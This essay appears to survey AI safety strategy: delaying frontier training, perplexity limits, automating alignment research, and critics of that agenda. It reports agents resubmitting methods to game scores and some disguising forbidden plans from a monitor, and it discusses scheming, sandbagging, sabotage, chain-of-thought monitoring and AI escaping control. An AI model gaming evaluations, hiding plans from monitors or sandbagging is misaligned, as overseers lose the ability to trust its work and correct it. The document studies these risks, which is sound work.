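The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), was published on 30 November and was the first to give figures for pacing. In it, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic moved the start from November to January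 and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of every frontier company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency increase it substantially. He also wants the law to require embedded evaluators, testing by government agencies or bodies they license, and risk assessments before training. His last principle would bar developers from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

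Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how the company would notice that it was wrong. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how far his position is from MIRI's, because fear of authoritarian rivals is no reason to oppose a pause that those rivals also observe.

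### Pachocki's shared limits

A speed limit requires some way to measure speed. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed a measure that developers already use during pretraining. A model reads a text that it did not see in training and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

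*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

and the perplexity is e^*L*. A lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, which consists of the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%. A recent model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

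Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes that he does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI systems could produce many rapid improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring would probably be too slow to keep up. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Developers would then set further limits in the same way.

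This is closer to a conditional halt than to a slower pace, because developers who kept to the agreement would have to stay below the limit until researchers reached the milestone, however long that took. Better algorithms also lower perplexity, so a perplexity limit would cover progress that a cap on computing power would miss.

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. No score corresponds to a particular task. Text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, so the score has a floor. The level of that floor is unknown, and near it small improvements may accompany large gains in ability. Training a model to reason step by step can also make it much more capable without changing its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, illustrates this last problem. OpenAI's scores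 hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the head of AI at Microsoft have also raised doubts about the measure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki named no first limit and no date. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up his idea in an essay, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They wanted to limit how far AI may exceed people and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they proposed no one to verify the limits and no penalty for crossing them.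 According to the article, their plan differs from Amodei's mainly in who decides, since OpenAI would rely on agreement between companies and Amodei on law.

### How a delay could make AI safer

Time does nothing by itself, so advocates of delay need to show how it would turn into safety. The formula from the previous section helps here. With *S* months of dependent steps, *P* person-months of shareable work and *n* researchers, a project takes *S* + *P*/*n* months. Let *D* be the distance that capability still has to cover before it becomes dangerous, and *g* the speed at which developers cover it. The research is ready in time if

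*S* + *P*/*n* ≤ *D*/*g*

More funding raises *n*, and pacing lowers *g*. Moving staff from capability research to safety does both, so judging it by its cost may understate its value.

In the earlier example, a hundred researchers needed a little over 25 months. If AGI is one year away, developers would have to cut their speed by slightly more than half. This may be less extreme than it sounds. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was a year earlier, and its researchers believe that AI's own help explains much of the change. On that estimate, halving the pace would return the company to roughly its speed in late 2025. A single six-week delay would extend the year to only about thirteen and a half months.

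A waiting period works differently because it applies again with each generation of models. Even if training took no time, a company that waited 14 days after every model could still produce 26 generations in a year. With a 90-day wait, it could produce only four. The wait hardly matters while a generation takes many months, but it could matter a lot if AI systems began to design their successors within weeks. Amodei intends the measure to address this danger. Since a company can keep using its older models during the wait, the real delay would be shorter than the rule suggests.

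The third benefit, the chance to study stronger models, depends on when the delay comes. If some of the research needs a model that can deceive its overseers, a halt before any such model exists gives researchers more time but no suitable model to study. A halt after models become uncontrollable would be too late. Pacing would therefore be most useful during weak superintelligence, which is its main advantage over an early and complete halt, provided that developers recognise the period while they are in it.

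### Where delay fails

The first risk of a slowdown is that nobody uses the time for alignment. Anthropic has begun moving staff from capability work to safety, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Much of this protects models against theft. That matters because a stolen model could undo any agreement to slow down, but it doesn't help anyone learn what goals a model has.

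Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a company has delayed or what it did with the time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The piece accepts that the schedule really did change, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to police because it exempts work on alignment and security, and the company decides which work counts as that and which as capability research. Embedded evaluators could help check compliance, although thezvi reports that companies worried about trade secrets have not given them the full access they were promised.

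Rivals may also carry on while one company delays. A company that leads its nearest competitor by three months can delay for up to three months without falling behind, but after that its caution no longer determines when the most capable model appears. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" and also limits what any of them can achieve alone. A longer delay can still help if others copy it. Amodei relies on this in what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company attract staff and customers until competitors adopt them.

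Finally, progress may build up out of sight. Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments continue at Anthropic during the delay and will make up for some of it. When pretraining starts, the new model can include every improvement found in the meantime, and possibly use more chips. Researchers call such a stored-up advance an overhang. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed pacing but expected research itself to hardly slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but a slower release schedule would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. If a company later released several withheld advances together, everyone else would have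 to adapt to them at once. Limits have to cover training and internal use to avoid both problems.

### China

Competition with China is the most common objection to any slowdown. Amodei was already taking it seriously in 2025, when he defended American export controls on advanced chips in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* summarises his plan as keeping a two-year lead and spending part of it on safety. He argued that if the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down.

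In November 2026 he estimated that the American lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The "extra year or two" that he hopes to gain is longer than that, so his proposal requires either a larger lead or a slowdown in China too. He seeks both, through tighter chip controls and an attempt at agreement, but the controls make agreement harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* newspaper described his September essay as an attempt to curb the country's AI development. President Trump also refused a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

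thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that the danger from China is manageable. MIRI rejects the premise that either country could win. If nobody can control a superintelligence, then the country that builds it first gains nothing, and both governments have a selfish reason to stop. That reasoning would make a treaty much easier to reach, but only after both governments came to believe it. So far they have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which falls well short of a limit on development.

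### Who gains from the rules

Some critics suspect that the companies want regulation because it would protect them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) charges that Amodei's rules would give auditors with financial and personal ties to Anthropic power over the whole industry. Rules can favour established companies, because a large firm can afford audits more easily than a new one. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much. However, Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

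Parts of the proposal don't fit the charge of self-interest well. A company seeking protection would normally want a national law that overrides stricter state laws and a shield against lawsuits for companies that comply, but Amodei opposes both. Even a self-interested proposal could be right about the danger, and suspicion about motives is more relevant to who should choose the evaluators than to whether to slow down. A government agency could appoint and pay the evaluators, which would answer much of the complaint.

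Competition law is a more practical obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products could look very much like one. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A statute that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement. A company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic has, but its lead over competitors limits how much it can do so.

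### Whether a few weeks are enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models separate us from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. On his pessimistic view of how it ends, a 14-day wait for each generation would give us 84 days of extra life. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h.

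The calculation leaves out the pretraining delay and any effect on other companies. Amodei also presents the 14 days as a first small step towards the longer wait he wants the law to require. But Häggström's main complaint is that Anthropic will not adopt the 60 to 90 days until its rivals are required to do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. This places him among those who think a leading company should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. The writer Scott Alexander argued against SURA, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was among those who replied in its favour.

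Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's response to the second essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei agrees with him that voluntary measures are not enough. They disagree about whether researchers could ever make superintelligent AI safe, and neither will learn much about that from a six-week delay.

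## The view that AI systems should do most of the alignment research

A slowdown gives alignment researchers more time. Another way to finish in time is to have AI systems do the research, so that more gets done each month. On this view, people only have to align a system that is about as good at alignment research as they are, and check its work well enough to rely on it. That system can then continue the work on aligning a superintelligence. Early effort should therefore go into making it safe to hand the research over.

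The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls such a system an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". He argues that anyone who could align a superintelligence unaided could also align this easier system, so automating the research is possible whenever direct alignment is, and may be possible in other cases too. He thinks the MVP is much easier to build, though he accepts that this is disputable. He also expects any AI system capable of escaping human control to be capable of first-rate alignment research. If so, somebody will probably have a good enough system for at least a while before anyone loses control, but it is unclear whether they can get it to do the work safely.

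People can automate alignment research and stay involved in it. Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research, and an alignment MVP could work under human supervision long before then.

### The Superalignment plan

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the best-known version of the plan. A new team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would use a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far to try to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence within four years. In an interview later that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team would train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. The automated researcher would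 align a somewhat more capable system, which would align the next one, and so on. Leike particularly wanted to hire machine-learning engineers who had done little alignment work before.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team before it had tested the plan. Leike moved to Anthropic, which has since run some of the first experiments on the plan.

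### The loop, step by step

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a chain of models in which Agent N helps to align Agent N+1, which helps to align Agent N+2. Each link has roughly five steps, and some need more trust in the model than others.

1. Agent N reads the existing research and proposes a method. People have to trust that it offers its best ideas, because they never see the ones it leaves out.
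2. Agent N writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. Trust matters less here, since people can keep the code and repeat the run. The agent still makes many small choices that affect the outcome, such as which behaviours to look for.
3. People or other models check the result. A checker that is another copy of Agent N may share the mistakes it is supposed to find.
4. People, and later the agents themselves, combine many results into an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Once agents do this, it requires the most trust of all, because no single experiment can confirm the answer.
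5. The developer applies the methods to Agent N+1 and, if the estimate is good enough, puts it to work on its own successor. All later research then depends on that estimate having been right.

People have to establish for themselves that the first agent is not scheming. Risk also builds up with each handover. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row were sound would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Advocates hope to improve these odds by making each model only slightly more capable than the last, so that existing models can still align it.

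### Research with a score to improve

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether models that already help to build their successors could also speed up alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the underlying experiment, in which AI agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. IFP, an American policy think tank, reports that the agents improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

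A larger test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in much smaller models.

| Failure | What the small model should stop doing |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Carrying out a harmful request that a user has disguised |
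| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
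| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method and explained it in writing before seeing any results, so that it could not change the explanation to fit them. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one AI chip to train the small model, and a separate program scored the result.

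The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. For each benchmark (a standard test), it was

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test with a maximum of 1 would close 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their results, which falls to zero if the model doesn't improve on just one benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

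The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not generalise.

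For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20%. The best of those six did far better than that average, since Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of it.

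Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, whereas the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Based on the experiment, they suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

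Each agent in the search cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the small models, and paying one researcher for eight hours would cost $1,200.

The agents relied a good deal on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published idea, and their score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% in a single trial without the literature survey. Giving them a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference. It seems that on these tasks agents need published work to draw on but can choose their own starting point.

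A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

Another trial came closer to a real handover because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying out training data on an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is less impressive than it sounds because Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the search used Petri as both its target and its final measure.

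The revised paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" from its title and adds "well-characterized". The more modest title is fair, because the agents succeeded on failures that people already knew how to measure.

### Research without one

The same model did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper, from a team that included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when data in tables has drifted from the data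 a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and access to rented chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

The agents handled the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed people to fix only one software fault. But the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

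The agents' early hypotheses were sensible, and the reviewers recognised some of their own first ideas among them. But the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests and wrote up narrower negative findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that the papers were not good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues reran the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the same budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

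The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control. Their verdict on these two papers seems secure, but it may not hold for other research questions or stronger models. Neither experiment included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

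Both experiments relied mainly on Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the model. Chen and colleagues' agents could make a hundred mistakes with little consequence because they could use a numerical score to identify the best attempt, whereas an automated alignment researcher would often have no such score.

### Work that nobody can grade

Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people judge the work. For some research, they only need to check whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think about the arguments, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Much alignment research is ordinary science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating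 that part.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, reply that the hardest judgements can't be left out, because deciding whether to trust the next model is one of them. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much those reveal. An agent trained to satisfy human reviewers will learn to avoid the errors they notice, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones they miss. Some may be errors no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model taking it.

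Combining good results can also lead to errors. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and it has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Papers by copies of one agent are especially likely to share assumptions.

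These errors can occur even if the agent is not scheming, and the first sign of them might be an irreversible failure. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that a handover might seem fine at first, which would make it easy to become complacent.

Carlsmith's answer is to start by automating the research that people can test by experiment. Agents would spend much of this early work improving the checks themselves, such as methods for detecting scheming or for predicting how a model will behave on tasks that nobody can grade. He is also somewhat reassured that capability research and other sciences face similar problems, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them, though he concedes that they may do so too late.

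Bowkis and colleagues don't reject automation either. They propose experiments to test whether the checks are good enough. In one, an agent hides errors in a body of research and people with AI assistance try to find them. Kirgis and colleagues' results on this are mixed. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found, but both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study doesn't show whether they would have recognised a good one.

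### A researcher that holds back

An agent with aims of its own could sabotage its research or sandbag, which means doing less than it is capable of. Sandbagging may be harder to detect because, unlike sabotage, it may leave no faulty work to discover. Even a reliable benchmark measures only how good an agent's method is, not whether the agent could have found a better one. Anthropic's alignment researchers want to deal with both threats soon, because later safety will depend on the work of the first automated researchers.

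Carlsmith sees three ways around the problem of scheming. It may not arise in the models people want to use for research. If it does, they may be able to detect or prevent it. Failing that, they might still get good research out of a scheming model, but he finds this option "quite scary" and thinks it would probably require very good ways of judging the output.

People currently have some ways to notice when an agent is holding back on alignment research. Human results provide a rough standard, and an agent that fell well short of it on alignment while excelling at similar work elsewhere would look suspicious. Anthropic also reports that when Opus 4.8 misbehaves, its written reasoning still tends to reveal it. Both advantages may fade as models improve. Once agents are better than any human researcher, nobody will know how well they can perform at full effort, and Anthropic warns that future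 models may reveal less in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their own agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

### When capability research speeds up too

If AI systems can do alignment research, they can presumably do capability research as well. In the notation of the previous section, alignment research is ready in time if *S* + *P*/*n* ≤ *D*/*g*. Suppose automation makes both kinds of research *k* times faster. Both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor, so nothing changes. But people also need some time, *H*, to check the results, and automation may not shorten that. The condition becomes

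(*S* + *P*/*n*)/*k* + *H* ≤ *D*/(*k*·*g*)

Suppose an alignment project needs 24 months of research and three months of human checking, and AI capabilities will become dangerous in 30 months. Without automation, the project finishes three months early. If automation makes both alignment and capabilities research ten times faster, the project's research takes 2.4 months and the checking still takes three, but capabilities become dangerous in three months, so the project finishes more than two months late.

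Alignment research may also gain less from automation than capability research, because capability researchers have more measurable targets to improve. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder alignment failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. Meanwhile, companies are automating research quickly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, and that by mid-August its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on AI models. These figures cover all of OpenAI's research, so they don't show how much of the work was on alignment.

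This activity may not yet have sped up capability growth. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, independent measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own tests suggested one.

People can also choose what agents work on. IFP proposes that governments set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and, when a company crosses one, give it incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or practical uses of AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar plan for a project run by the US government. A board would limit what automated researchers may do, oversight would increase as they sped up the work, and the project would prepare an agenda for using them on safety.

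Carlsmith still considers slowing down extremely important and does not offer automation as a substitute for it. He doubts that governments will manage a long global pause, and if they manage only a short one, the outcome will depend heavily on whether anyone can safely automate alignment research. In the example above, if agents sped up alignment research tenfold while a pacing agreement held capability research to its old speed, the project would take less than six months of the 30 available.

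### Paying for a handover

This view mainly changes what a funder should buy first. If agents can search for training methods at $4 an hour, hiring many more people to do the same search is poor value. Good tests are scarcer. Chen and colleagues' agents needed benchmarks to work on, and none exist for failures that are new or very rare. Open-ended research needs expert graders, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each one took specialists days to review. Funders can pay now for benchmarks, graders, trials with deliberately hidden errors, and the computing power to run them. Some ordinary alignment research by people is still worth funding, partly because the agents learn from it. Carlsmith worries that such a young field has too few examples and experts to train a good automated researcher.

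The rest of the money might be worth more later. Carlsmith warns that people could succeed in building an alignment MVP and still fail because they gave it too little time, computing power or staff. At the prices in Anthropic's experiment, $10 million would pay for about 67,000 hours of a human researcher's time or 2.5 million hours of an agent's. Agents are currently of little use on open-ended questions, but if that changed, a funder with money in reserve could buy a great deal of research within weeks. Ord similarly points out that money stays useful, while early work on a specific problem may turn out to be misdirected.

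Money alone might not be enough, however. When agents become good at research, every AI company will want to use them, computing power may become scarce, and the best models may not be for sale. A funder would need to arrange access to computing power and models in advance. It would also need to decide in advance what evidence it would require before releasing the money, such as evidence that agents' answers to unpublished questions satisfy the original researchers and that reviewers reliably find planted errors. A foundation that takes six months to approve a grant could miss a short period of weak superintelligence altogether.

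## The view that this is the wrong priority, or that it speeds AI up

MIRI, Amodei and Carlsmith disagree about how to make very capable AI safe in time, but they all think the effort is worth making. Some critics think this work draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. Others doubt that AI will become as capable, or as hard to control, as advocates of early research assume. Some people within the field also worry that alignment research makes AI more capable and so brings the danger closer.

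### Harms that already exist

Employers, police forces and governments already use AI in ways that discriminate against people or put them under surveillance, and a few companies control the most capable models. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that talk of AGI draws attention away from these problems. Setting out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but reject any way of setting priorities that lets the risk of extinction outweigh everything else.

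Loi and colleagues direct much of their criticism at longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. On this view, if a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point counts as saving ten billion lives, which outweighs any measure against discrimination. Loi and colleagues object that the percentage in such a calculation comes from asking people for their opinions about something that has never happened, not from a measured frequency.

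They also suspect that the method favours dangers with a short, simple causal story. For example, violations of human rights might erode democracy, which might leave countries unable to cooperate and so unable to deal with a threat to their existence. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but say longtermists pay it far less attention. They concede that it would take empirical research to establish how common this bias is.

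Loi and colleagues add that worrying about extinction suits AI companies. They argue that business continues if AI stays controllable, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. In the meantime, safety research makes a company look responsible. This argument is harder to believe now than in 2025, since OpenAI has paused training and Anthropic has delayed a model on safety grounds.

Their evidence about funding is thin. They cite a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong for the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, directed to AI safety, but they give no comparable figure for work on present harms. AlgorithmWatch itself develops methods for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights, tests chatbots for election misinformation, and investigates data centres, algorithmic discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI.

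The usual reply is that safety and ethics research share problems and methods. Roytburg and Miller pair interpretability with the ethics field's work on transparency, and scalable oversight with its work on accountability. An inspector asking why a model rejected a loan application and a researcher checking whether a model is deceiving its graders both need to trace an output to its causes. Neither field crowds out the other in the conference papers Roytburg and Miller counted, of which 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. But paper counts are a poor guide to funding. Most of the potential for cooperation also remains unused, since 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

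Shared methods don't help much with concentrated power, because a model that does exactly what its developer intends may be an even better surveillance tool. The objection is right on this point, but it is weaker against alignment research in general, which can be justified by the interests of people alive today without counting future generations. Whether alignment research takes money from work on discrimination also depends on the funder. A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them, but a company that moves staff from capability research to safety does not reduce the funding for work on discrimination.

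### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to the premise that AI is becoming something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI now, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

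The prediction depends on how technologies spread. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. In diffusion, people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, diffusion into safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can happen. A model passing a professional exam is therefore evidence of progress in invention, but very weak evidence of how the model will affect the profession.

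Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as usually described, as an incoherent idea. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and rely mainly on resilience against catastrophe, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. For a funder, this would mean paying for research into how people actually use AI and what goes wrong, and for stronger defences for possible targets of attack. They also point to many forms of control besides alignment, including audits, monitoring and limits on access. Much of this is what others call AI control research, so Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mainly with those who want to align a superintelligence.

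Their argument also does not extend to laws on AI's present harms, such as deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs and environmental damage, as a reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell notes.

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many people. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange and suggested that readers persuaded by GPT-5 might not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive model should not count against the thesis. How quickly organisations adopt AI and whether ordinary safeguards work would be better evidence.

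The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 partly supports them on both points, since safeguards that OpenAI already had would probably have made it much less likely. But it also reveals a gap in their argument. OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved, so the damage came before any diffusion. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives no protection from a model whose only user is its developer, and AI companies are adopting their own tools very quickly.

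In the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, agents handled the engineering but failed at open-ended research. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for its popularity is not evidence about how fast AI will spread.

### LeCun's doubts about language models

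Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but not through language models. He argues that text contains little of what a child learns by watching and handling things. He has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each token independently has a probability *e* of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

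(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 0.1%, the chance is about 37% for a 1,000-token answer and less than 0.01% for a 10,000-token one. Agents now work for days and produce far more than 10,000 tokens, yet they still complete some difficult tasks. The weak point is probably the assumption that errors are independent and final, since a model can often correct its own mistakes.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a different design, in which the system would use an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and choose actions that minimise a cost function. Designers would permanently fix part of that function. He would therefore put effort into new designs with safety built in rather than into controlling systems that nobody knows how to build. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people,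 LeCun replied that someone first needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

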